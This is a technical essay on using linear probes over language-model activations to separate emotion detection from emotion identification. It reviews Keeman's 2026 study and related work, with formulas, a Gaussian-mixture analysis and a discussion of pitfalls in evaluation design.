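# Detecting that text is emotional and identifying which emotion it carries: two measurements on language-model activations

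## Two questions about the same activations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, on these numbers to find out what information they contain about the text, without changing the model. If a probe can tell angry texts from sad ones, the activations contain information about anger and sadness. A probe can't show whether the model feels anything.

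In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) ran six language models on a set of texts, one of which describes a kitchen table set for two. One plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photo and a small urn sit across from a woman's seat. Most readers will recognise grief, although no word in the passage names an emotion. A researcher can train a probe to answer either of two questions about the activations this passage produces. Detection is deciding whether the text is emotional or neutral, and identification is deciding which of several emotions it carries.

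Keeman, a clinical psychologist at Keido Labs in Liverpool, found that probes detected emotion almost perfectly in passages of this kind and identified the particular emotion somewhat less well. From this and other evidence, Keeman concluded that models perform two separable computations, "affect reception" and "emotion categorization". The emotions to identify were the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight primary ones, and Keeman wrote the passages for the most intense form of each, shown in parentheses: joy (ecstasy), trust (admiration), fear (terror), surprise (amazement), sadness (grief), disgust (loathing), anger (rage) and anticipation (vigilance).

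### Where the activations come from

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in Keeman's study, that vector has 2,048 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, sixteen in this model, and each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "urn" can come to reflect the untouched plate. The feed-forward sublayer works on each token's vector by itself. Both sublayers add their output to the vector and leave the earlier contents in the sum. This running total is the residual stream. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write the update for token *t* at layer *l* as

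$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the feed-forward sublayer.

In these models, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones, so only the activations at the last token can reflect the whole text. The model also computes its next word from these activations. Tak and colleagues and Keeman both ask the model for an emotion label and take the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the label would appear.

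### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. For several classes at once the formula is

$$\hat{y} = W^{\top}x + b$$

where *x* is the activation vector, *W* has one column of weights for each class, and *b* holds a constant for each class. An eight-way probe produces eight scores for every text, and the emotion with the highest score is its answer. A two-way probe needs only one score and a cut-off, above which a text counts as emotional.

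The two probes also train on different texts. A two-way probe needs neutral examples as well as emotional ones, and training fits its weights to whatever separates the two groups. An eight-way probe on Plutchik's emotions needs no neutral text. Its weights depend on how emotions such as rage, grief and terror differ from one another, so anything all eight share doesn't help it tell them apart.

Only scores on held-out texts count, meaning texts not used in training. Keeman had 96 emotional vignettes and 96 neutral ones. A linear probe with 2,048 weights can sort 192 training texts perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one, so a perfect training score is uninformative. The usual solution is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the texts into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

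Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. If an eight-way probe gets 60 of 80 texts right, its accuracy is 75%, while guessing among eight equally common emotions would get about 10 right, or 12.5%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a two-way probe gives two emotional texts the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two neutral texts 0.6 and 0.1, the emotional text scores higher in three of the four possible emotional-neutral pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe labels only two of the four texts correctly, an accuracy of 50%. The difference between a detection score and an identification score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric each one uses.

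Unlike probes, activation patching and knockouts interfere with the model's processing. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If the answer shifts towards the emotion of the first text, the copied activations affect the answer. In a knockout, the researcher replaces the output of one component with zeros or random numbers. A drop in accuracy indicates that the component contributed to the task.

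### Earlier work on decoding emotion

Tak and colleagues combined probes, patching and knockouts on ten models of roughly one to fourteen billion parameters. Their texts came from crowd-enVENT, a corpus that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger built by asking people to describe an event that had caused a particular emotion in them (*Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, 2023). Probe accuracy rose with depth and levelled off around the middle of each model, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Patching worked at about the same depth. Copying the attention output of layers 9 to 11 in that model transferred the emotion label from one text to another, but copying it from much earlier or later layers did not.

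Two features of the study limit these findings. The results cover only texts that the model had already labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. Also, when the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers rose considerably. A linear probe's failure at a layer therefore shows only that no weighted sum of the activations recovers the information, which may still be present.

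Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used a much larger dataset of about 400,000 Reddit-style utterances, which another language model had sorted into seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Their probes were small two-layer networks. At layer 0, before any attention, accuracy was at chance (14%) because the last token's starting vector contains no information about the words before it. A quarter of the way through the layers, accuracy reached 64% in Qwen3-4B and 74% in LLaMA 3.2-3B. It peaked in the middle to late layers, at 80% and 78% respectively. A related probe could still recover the emotion of a user's message from activations hundreds of tokens into the model's reply.

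Both sets of texts included neutral as a label, and each study summarized its probes' performance in a single accuracy figure, which mixes detection with identification. A probe that confuses anger with disgust fails at identification, and one that labels mild sadness as neutral fails at detection, but both can have the same accuracy. Zhang and Zhong found that anger and disgust overlapped almost completely in every model they plotted, which suggests that much of the error was in identification. Keeman uses separate probes for detection and identification.

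### The keyword problem

Keeman's main complaint about the earlier work was that a probe's score doesn't distinguish detecting an emotion from detecting an emotional word. A probe that picks out sadness in "I was devastated by the loss" may have found sadness in the activations, or only the word "devastated". Keeman compares this to a screening test for depression that catches only the patients who say they are depressed.

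Keeman's claim that every existing study relied on texts with explicit emotion words is overstated. Tak and colleagues print examples from the crowd-enVENT corpus that name no emotion, including "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", labelled pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife", labelled fear. The corpus mixes texts with and without emotion words, but the earlier studies did not compare the two.

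People also find it hard to identify which emotion a text carries when it has no emotion keywords. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a writer who had put together a funeral service for an aunt. Most readers took the sentence as sad, but the writer had felt proud. According to Tak and colleagues, human readers of crowd-enVENT recover the writer's label only about half the time, compared with around 7% by chance. Some of a probe's errors on such texts may therefore occur because the texts don't contain enough information to identify the writer's emotion.

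A keyword-free text needs a neutral partner that resembles it in everything except the emotion. Keeman (2026) gives an example from *AIPsy-Affect*, a later and larger set of 480 texts. In the emotional version, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty, with his brother's signature on six withdrawals over nine months. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the six entries are automatic deposits. The people, the objects and the length are nearly the same.

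Keeman ran an off-the-shelf emotion classifier on these texts, and its results were similar to the probes'. It gave the emotional vignettes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for their neutral counterparts. But it identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional vignettes, compared with 82.5% of keyword-rich texts. Most of its predictions for the vignettes were disgust. The classifier has seven labels and the vignettes cover eight emotions, which may explain part of the failure.

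Text with the names of emotions removed still contains words associated with those emotions. In many texts, for example, an urn beside a photograph is associated with mourning. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how informative such associations are using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. He averaged these vectors over stories written by a language model that was told never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. This method ignores word order and runs no language model on the stories at test time. The averages still identified the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. In human-written Reddit comments, dropping every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

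Success on keyword-free text therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe has found the emotion's name, but word associations could still explain the result. A harder test keeps the wording fixed. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They extracted directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, then varied only the number in a sentence about how many milligrams of Tylenol someone had taken for back pain. Activation along these directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Averaged word vectors cannot easily account for that change, and Barenholtz himself points to tests of this kind as better evidence about the model.

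### Decodable, used, separately computed

Claims about emotion in language models come in three strengths, and evidence for a weaker claim does not also support a stronger one.

Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the activations on held-out texts. This is the weakest claim, and it does not require the information to be prominent. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) clustered activations from seven models without using emotion labels. The clearest split was between positive and negative emotion, but linear probes on the same models still recovered much finer distinctions.

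A model *uses* information if changing that information changes what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues showed this for emotion by steering the model, which means adding an emotion direction to its activations while it runs. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity's description raised the model's preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303 points. They state that none of this implies subjective experience.

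*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. The researchers took eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models and trained probes only on each text's position along those directions. The probes told positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models classify tweets themselves. This lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did, when the size of the change was matched. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and not statistically significant. The probes' accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much these particular directions mattered, though the models may well have drawn on the same sentiment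 information elsewhere in their activations.

Two abilities are *separately computed* if different parts of the model compute each one. This is the strongest claim, and the one that Keeman makes about detection and identification. Information can be decodable and used without being separately computed. For example, a single set of components could produce a single representation from which one probe easily decodes "emotional" and another decodes "grief" with some errors. Alone, a gap between the two probes' scores shows only a difference in decodability. Keeman acknowledges that linear probing is only correlational, and also ran patching and knockout experiments to investigate the underlying computation.

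## Why the two probes can score differently

The two probes can score differently even if the model has no separate mechanisms for detecting and identifying emotion. Both read the same activation vector, but they depend on different features of it and are trained on different numbers of examples. An artificial representation in which every emotion's position is known exactly shows how large a gap these differences can produce.

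### Counting the information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the option. The mutual information between activations *X* and a label *Y*, written *I(X;Y)*, is the average amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label.

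Let *Y* be a text's full label, either "neutral" or one of eight emotions, and let *D* be 1 for an emotional text and 0 for a neutral one. Anyone who knows *Y* also knows *D*, so the information about *Y* splits into the information about *D* and whatever remains to be learned once *D* is known. A neutral text has no further label to learn. This leaves

$$I(X;Y) = I(X;D) + P(D=1)\,I(X;Y \mid D=1)$$

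where *I(X;D)* is the information available for detection, *I(X;Y|D=1)* is the information available for identification among emotional texts, and *P(D=1)* is the share of texts that are emotional.

In Keeman's set of vignettes, half the texts are neutral and the eight emotions are equally common. Detection can therefore yield at most 1 bit of information. Identification can yield up to 3 bits per emotional text, or 1.5 bits averaged over all texts, so detection accounts for 40% of the 2.5-bit maximum. Zhang and Zhong cut their neutral class to the same size as each of their six emotion classes. With classes of equal size, detection accounts for only 0.59 of 2.81 bits, or 21%, so a single accuracy figure mostly reflects identification.

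Activations can contain the information needed to detect emotion without the information needed to identify it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model produced one activation vector for all emotional texts and another for all neutral texts. A probe could then detect emotion perfectly but could only guess which emotion a text carried. Now suppose each of eight emotions had its own vector, but neutral texts were spread evenly over the same eight vectors. An eight-way probe would identify the emotion in every emotional text correctly, because its task is only to distinguish between emotions in texts that carry one. Detection would be at chance, because any given vector would be as likely to come from a neutral text as from an emotional one.

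Keeman uses information theory to argue that detecting emotion is a simpler computation than identifying which emotion is present, so detection should emerge earlier in the network and depend less on wording. Detection does involve fewer bits in this design, but the number of bits doesn't determine how easily a probe can extract them, as the example with neutral texts spread over eight vectors shows. The argument also weakens the case for two mechanisms. If detection is simply the easier task, any model should show a gap between the two probes' scores, including one with a single mechanism.

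Mutual information is also a limited guide to probe scores because it describes an ideal reader with unlimited data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposed treating probing as estimating mutual information, then showed that a model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. By that measure, the choice of layer would make no difference. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) responded with a measure that accounts for limited data and ease of extraction, under which processing can increase the information a reader obtains. Probe scores are closer to this second measure, so they depend on how the activations are arranged and on the number of training texts.

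### A representation with two parts

Suppose that the activations of neutral texts scatter around one point, which can serve as the origin. Texts with emotion *k* scatter around another point,

$$\mu_k = a\,u + b\,e_k$$

where *u* is a direction common to all eight emotions and *e<sub>k</sub>* is a direction that belongs to emotion *k* alone. These nine directions are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The number *a* is the strength of the shared component, which every emotional text has and neutral texts lack, and *b* is the strength of the category component, which differs from one emotion to another. Individual texts deviate from their group's centre by random noise, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

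Statisticians call this arrangement a Gaussian mixture. It is much simpler than real activations but can still be a useful guide to how classifiers behave. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) derived exact results for linear classifiers trained on such mixtures in high dimensions. They found that in several cases the learning curves for these mixtures closely matched those of classifiers trained on real data.

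A linear probe for detection reduces each text to its position along one direction. The best direction runs from the neutral centre to the average of the eight emotional centres, which lies at a distance of √(*a*² + *b*²/8). The category component adds little to this distance because each emotion's own direction makes up only an eighth of the average. Along this line, the positions of a random emotional text and a random neutral text each have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that the emotional text is further along:

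$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{detection}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/8}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*.

For identification, one option is to measure how well a probe separates each emotion from the other seven, which is called a one-versus-rest score. The best direction then runs from the average of the other seven centres to the centre of emotion *k*. All eight centres include the same *a·u*, so it cancels out. The remaining distance is *b*√(8/7), and

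$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{identification}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\sqrt{8/7}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The other option is to have the probe choose among all eight emotions. The best linear probe measures a text's position along each of the eight category directions and picks the largest. The reading for the correct emotion averages *b*, and the other seven average zero. If the correct reading is *z*, each of the others falls below it with probability Φ(*z*), so the probe is right with probability

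$$\text{accuracy} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z-b)\,\Phi(z)^7\,dz$$

where φ is the normal density. The same integral appears in the psychology of hearing. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, calculated it for listeners who must say which one of several possible signals they heard. With eight alternatives and *b* = 2.06, they obtained 0.728. With only two alternatives, the integral reduces to Φ(*b*/√2), the formula for an AUROC. At *b* = 2, accuracy is 92% with two alternatives and 71% with eight. The readings are equally good in both cases, but with eight alternatives there are more wrong readings that noise could push to the top.

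The table gives the scores for a shared component of 4 and two strengths of the category component. Detection accuracy is for a cut-off halfway between the neutral centre and the emotional average.

| Score | *a* = 4, *b* = 4 | *a* = 4, *b* = 2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection AUROC | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Identification AUROC, one-versus-rest | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.5 |
| Detection accuracy | 98.3% | 97.9% | 50% |
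| Identification accuracy, eight-way | 98.6% | 71.1% | 12.5% |

Halving the category component hardly affects detection, but it creates a gap between detection and identification of 6.3 points in AUROC, or 27 points in accuracy. The detection probe's answers still convey about 0.85 of a possible 1 bit, down from 0.88, while the identification probe's answers convey about 1.3 of a possible 3 bits, down from 2.9. Both probes use the same vector for each text, with no separate computation in the representation for detection and identification, and differ only in which part of the vector helps them.

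The largest gap Keeman reports is 6.7 AUROC points, for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. A single representation can therefore produce a gap of about that size. Llama's activations may still be arranged differently from the mixture, and a weak category component is only one possible cause. Weakening the whole emotional signal evenly can also open a gap if detection starts with a larger margin than identification.

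A shared component appears whenever the vectors for different emotions overlap, so it need not be a separate detection mechanism. Suppose a model represented eight emotions with eight vectors of length *r*, and every pair had a cosine similarity of *c*, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way. Each vector would then split into a common part of length *r*√*c* and an individual part of length *r*√(1−*c*). The case with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 is the same as eight vectors of length 4.47 with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

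Such an overlap would arise if texts about rage, grief and terror had something in common that the neutral texts lacked, such as high stakes for the people involved. More overlap at the same length would make detection easier and identification harder, with no change in how the model computes either. The overlap could also come from a component dedicated to detecting emotion, which writes its result along *u*. The two cases would produce identical activations, so no probe could tell them apart.

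### When detection is harder

Detecting that a text is emotional can be harder than identifying which emotion it carries. In a representation with a single dimension, pleasantness, joyful texts might score high, grieving texts low and neutral texts in between. A single cut-off would then separate joy from grief, but separating neutral texts from both would take two.

The same thing can happen with eight emotions. If the shared component is removed from the mixture and *b* stays at 4, identification is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.999, but detection falls to 0.84. Detection remains above chance because all eight category directions still lie partly on the same side of neutral. That advantage disappears if the eight centres move together, keeping their distances from one another, until their average coincides with the neutral centre. Identification still has an AUROC of 0.999 and an accuracy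 of 98.6%, but a linear detection probe has no good direction to use, because moving towards some emotions means moving away from others. The probe can score seven emotions slightly above neutral by scoring the eighth below it, but this raises its AUROC only to about 0.57.

The activations still contain the information needed for detection. Neutral texts lie close to the centre, and emotional ones lie far from it in one direction or another. A detector that used the largest of the eight category readings would have an AUROC above 0.95, but a two-way linear probe can't apply that rule because it isn't a weighted sum of the activations. The two-layer probes that Zhang and Zhong trained could in principle, because they set negative values to zero between the layers and can therefore respond to movement in several opposite directions. Even a linear probe could succeed if it had nine options,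 the eight emotions and neutral, because it could output "neutral" whenever no emotion had a high score.

Keeman's two-way linear probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, so the activations for those texts cannot be arranged with neutral at the centre and the emotions around it. The emotional vignettes must share some component that a linear probe can read, which may come from emotion or from another feature they have in common.

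### The same problem in human perception

Psychologists asked a similar question about people decades earlier. In a typical experiment, a listener hears noise that may contain one of several faint tones, and reports whether there was a tone and, if so, which one. Listeners detect a tone more often than they both detect and correctly identify it, and researchers wanted to know whether this meant the two tasks involved different processes.

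Starr, Metz, Lusted and Goodenough published a theorem in 1975 that predicts how often an observer will both detect and identify a signal, using only the observer's detection performance and the number of possible signals. It assumes that the signals are equally easy to detect and are orthogonal, like the category directions in the mixture. The prediction follows if the observer has a separate channel for each signal and relies on whichever channel gives the strongest reading. If this reading exceeds a threshold, the observer reports a signal and names the one matching that channel. Identification uses the same readings as detection, but is worse because noise in the wrong channel sometimes exceeds the reading in the right one.

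The evidence for the theorem was mixed. *Temporal Factors in Sonar Target Classification* (Swets, 1979) summarised experiments in which observers looked for patterns of lines in a display that appeared a little at a time. After each step, they said whether a pattern was present and which one it was. The results supported both a model that treated detection and identification as parts of one process and a model that predicted the joint score from detection alone.

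In *Detection and recognition*, Parasuraman, Richer and Beatty (1982) tested ten listeners with two or four possible tones and found that the theorem consistently overestimated their performance. With four tones, for example, it predicted that listeners would give an unsure "yes" and name the right tone on 14% of trials with a tone, but they did so on 11%.

The listeners also had to name a tone when they thought there had been none. With four tones, they were right 52% of the time after an unsure "no", compared with 25% by chance. A single process also predicts this apparent identification without detection, because the strongest channel can be the right one even when its reading is below the threshold. The theorem predicted more correct answers after an unsure "no" than the listeners gave. Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that detection and identification are partly independent processes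 that run at the same time. Their recordings of brain activity were better evidence for this, because an early component varied only with detection and a late one only with identification.

This approach compares identification with what a single process would predict, which is a better test than comparing it with detection directly, but it is difficult to apply to emotion. In the tone experiments, detection can predict identification because orthogonal signals share no component, so both abilities depend on the same signal strength. If the signals share a component, detection can be excellent whether the category component is strong or weak, so it no longer predicts identification.

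### Twelve texts per emotion

The scores in the mixture so far are for probes that already use the best direction. A real probe has to estimate that direction from its training texts, and Keeman's design provides many more texts for detection than for identifying each emotion. Each emotion has only 12 of the 96 emotional texts. With five-fold cross-validation, a detection probe trains on about 77 emotional and 77 neutral texts. A probe that separates one emotion from the rest trains on about 10 examples of that emotion and 67 of the others.

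The effect is easiest to calculate for a very simple linear probe, which takes the average activations of each group and uses the difference between them as its weights. The averages contain sampling error in every dimension, including the many dimensions that have nothing to do with emotion. If the true centres are a distance *s* apart, the groups have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> training texts, and there are *p* dimensions, the AUROC on new texts is approximately

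$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2\left[s^2 + p\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\right]}}\right)$$

The term with *p* is the accumulated sampling error. With unlimited training texts it vanishes, and the formula reduces to Φ(*s*/√2), as before. The table applies the full formula to the mixture with *a* = 4 and *b* = 4, where *s*² is 18 for detection and 18.3 for identification, so the two tasks are almost equally easy for a probe with enough data.

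| Dimensions with noise | Detection AUROC | Identification AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, with unlimited texts | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 200 | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 0.972 | 0.865 |
| 2,048 | 0.934 | 0.788 |

With 2,048 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.2-1B, having fewer examples per emotion creates a gap of almost 15 points. Keeman's probes scored far higher on both tasks than probes do on the mixture, so the emotional signal in real activations must be stronger, or the noise must be confined to fewer directions. With 200 noisy dimensions, the gap is 1.9 points, similar to the 1.1 to 1.9 points Keeman found in the larger models. A shortage of examples could therefore have produced those gaps even if the models represent both kinds of information equally strongly, though this doesn't prove that it did.

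The type of probe also matters when data are scarce. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several types on a different task, recognising high-stakes conversations. Some of the more complex probes needed a minimum amount of training data to reach their best AUROC, while a simpler one that averages over the text did best on small datasets. A probe that suits detection, with 77 examples per class, may therefore be a poor choice for identification, with only 10 per class.

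The number of classes does not in itself put identification at a disadvantage. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) describes a common method, one-versus-all, that trains a separate two-way classifier for each class. Each of these classifiers has few positive examples. But a method that treats the classes together can use data from all of them to learn which dimensions matter. *Classification with many classes* (2015) analysed a classifier that first discards uninformative dimensions, and found that having more classes can make this selection more reliable and so improve accuracy. Keeman used logistic regression, which would not gain this benefit because its ordinary form doesn't discard any dimensions.

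### Disputed and overlapping labels

If one reader labels a vignette as terror and another labels it as vigilance, they disagree about the emotion but agree that the text is emotional. Such disagreements limit how well any probe can identify the emotion, but they do not affect detection.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a probe that always recovers the emotion most readers would see. Suppose that a fraction η of the emotional texts carry a different label, chosen at random from the other seven. Among the texts labelled as grief, a share 1−η really are about grief, and so are a share η/7 of the texts with other labels. The probe gives all the real grief texts the same high score and all other texts the same low score. Counting ties as half, its one-versus-rest AUROC is

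$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-\eta) - \tfrac{\eta}{7}\right] = 1 - \tfrac{4}{7}\eta$$

If 11 of the 96 vignettes had labels like this, the AUROC would be about 0.935, the same as in the mixture with a weak category component, but accuracy would be 89% instead of 71%. Reporting both metrics could therefore help researchers tell the two causes apart.

Keeman chose all the labels without an independent panel to check them, and lists this as a limitation. Even carefully tested vignettes leave some room for disagreement. In one set that Keeman cites, readers chose the intended emotion more than 80% of the time.

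Even so, random labelling errors can explain very little of the gap in the smaller models. All six models received the same texts with the same labels, and the base version of Gemma-2-9B had an identification AUROC of 0.989. By the formula above, only about two vignettes could then be randomly mislabelled. But a high score does not show that other readers would agree with the labels. If one author consistently labels a certain kind of scene as vigilance when others would label it as terror, a probe trained on that author's labels can learn the same pattern and still score well.

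Larger datasets have the same problems with labels and rare emotions. Iyer and colleagues used Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions and neutral. Annotators agreed relatively little on nervousness, and only 39 comments were labelled as grief and 51 as pride, compared with 12,823 as neutral. The researchers also excluded about 7,100 comments that did not have exactly one label, so their results leave out comments with mixed emotions, which may be among the hardest to classify.

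They then merged the 28 labels into seven broader groups, and into four types of sentiment, and trained linear probes at each level on the same activations. They scored the probes by macro F1, which balances missed examples against false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. Across seven models, macro F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.40 with 28 labels, 0.51 to 0.56 with seven and 0.62 to 0.65 with four. Scores rose substantially as the labels became coarser, although the activations were unchanged. Merging leaves fewer labels to choose from and more examples of each, and confusing fear with nervousness no longer counts as an error. These results don't directly compare detection with identification, because neutral was an option at every level.

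## How the gap is measured

To measure the gap, a researcher chooses texts, a token, a layer, a probe, a way of splitting the data and a metric. Any of these choices can change one score more than the other. For example, Keeman's largest gap is 6.7 points of AUROC, but about 13 points on a scale where chance is zero.

### Texts and neutral controls

A detection probe can use any consistent difference between emotional and neutral texts, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it detects emotion if the neutral texts are poorly matched. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how easily a probe can get a perfect score. A model split two kinds of biography into short factual claims. One kind contained an altered year, the other was vague and full of pronouns, and the model received different instructions for each. Probes trained to tell which kind of biography a claim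 came from had an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer.

Keeman's 96 neutral texts cover the same topics as the emotional vignettes, but Keeman describes them as comparatively flat and procedural. A probe might therefore be detecting vivid writing instead of emotion. To check, Keeman tested one detection probe on 24 vivid neutral scenes about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and it classified none of them as emotional. But these scenes have no human stakes, so the probe could still be detecting stakes or conflict.

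In the later set of 480 texts, 192 vignettes are each paired with a closely matched neutral text, but some differences in vocabulary remain. Keeman scored these texts with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from a list of positive and negative words. Keeman's reported test statistic implies that a random vignette scores as more negative than a random neutral text 69% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.69. Words such as "death" and "wrong" contributed to the difference. A detection probe should clearly beat this kind of baseline before anyone credits the model with more than word associations.

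Identification has no equivalent of the neutral partner. A grief vignette and a rage vignette describe different events, so a probe may separate them by subject matter. Using the same topics for every emotion reduces this problem. Keeman expanded the later set from three topics to six because, with three or fewer, it is hard to tell whether a representation is specific to an emotion or to a topic.

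### Token and prompt

Keeman's prompt contains two worked examples with emotion words, then the text to be classified, then "Answer:". The probes use the activations at that final colon. The emotion words in the examples could help the probes, so Keeman repeated the test without examples on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Detection stayed at 1.000, and identification rose from 0.934 to 0.938.

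The choice of token can matter much more. Iyer and colleagues clustered the same model's activations and measured how well the clusters matched emotion labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. With 28 labels, the match was 0.171 at the last position of the prompt and 0.045 when they averaged the activations over the text's tokens. With four types of sentiment, the corresponding scores were 0.129 and 0.010. Asking the model to identify the emotion also raised the match, from 0.106 to 0.171 for 28 labels and from 0.056 to 0.129 for four.

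Token position and prompt changed the coarse and fine clustering scores by different proportions. Probe scores can behave differently, but the gap between detection and identification could also change with position and prompt, so both probes should use the same token after the same prompt.

### Layer and regularization

Keeman reports identification at the layer where its AUROC was highest. Choosing that layer using the same texts used to compute the score inflates the result, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Detection was already at its maximum and could not be inflated, so this bias makes the gap look smaller. It may also favour larger models, since Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has only 16. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, which limits the effect.

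Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this problem. Khan and colleagues chose theirs by how well emotion directions worked on two emotion datasets, averaging over three neighbouring layers and giving most weight to the dataset with the lower score. They then used that layer for all their sentiment experiments. If there is too little data to set some aside, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which selects the layer by an inner cross-validation within each outer training set and uses the outer test texts only for the final score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) selected both the layer and the regularization strength this way. Iyer and colleagues did not, so they describe their probe results as descriptive.

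Detection and identification should also be compared at the same layer, as they are in Keeman's main figure. Detection peaks within the first 38% of the layers in every model and identification peaks later, so the gap would be larger at an early layer than at the layer where identification peaks. Plotting both scores at every layer shows how much the gap depends on the layer chosen.

Regularization penalises large weights during training, which makes a probe less likely to fit noise. The best strength depends on the amount of data and the clarity of the signal, so it can differ between the two probes. Khan and colleagues tried seven strengths and chose among them using validation data. The values used to rescale the activations must also be calculated without the test texts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) calculated each feature's mean and spread separately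 within every training fold.

### Which texts go into which fold

A neutral partner closely resembles its vignette but has the opposite detection label. If a random split puts the vignette in the training set and its partner in the test set, the probe may give the partner the vignette's label. Yen found this error in an earlier version of the biography study, whose training data also consisted of similar pairs with opposite labels. At one layer, accuracy was 24% when pairs were split, below the 50% expected by chance, and 56% when each pair was kept together.

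Random splits create a different problem for identification. Keeman's original vignettes come in groups of four with the same emotion and topic, such as grief over a death. Five-fold cross-validation stratified by emotion puts two or three of each emotion's 12 vignettes in each fold, so the training set always includes at least one vignette from the same group as each test vignette. The probe could learn to recognise scenes of bereavement instead of the emotion of grief. Recognising the topic would help less with detection, because neutral texts cover the same topics.

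Splitting pairs can therefore lower the detection score, and sharing topics between training and test sets can raise the identification score. Both make the gap look smaller. Keeman's detection scores were too high for split pairs to have lowered them much, but shared topics could have raised the identification scores.

Holding out a whole topic solves both problems if each vignette and its neutral partner stay on the same side of the split. A probe trained on grief over deaths and failed relationships must then recognise grief over a ruined career. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used this method to test whether probes could recognise politically sensitive text about China. Training accuracy was 100% for every topic at every layer. But when probes were trained on five topics and tested on Tibet, accuracy in Qwen3-8B was 62.5% at layers 6 to 9 and rose to 87.5% by layer 12.

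The two tasks should also have equal numbers of training texts per class. One way to arrange this is to use only two-way probes, some separating an emotion from its own neutral partners and others separating one emotion from another. Every probe then has the same number of examples per class, metric and chance level. In the two-part representation described earlier, an emotion's centre lies √(*a*² + *b*²) from neutral and *b*√2 from another emotion's centre, so a gap in favour of detection would appear only if the shared component (*a*) were stronger than the category component (*b*).

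### Control labels

Shuffling the labels is a simple check for leaks. If the researcher randomly reassigns the emotion labels and retrains the probe, its accuracy on held-out texts should fall to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this ten times per probe for several tasks. In a task with a 50% baseline, the average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

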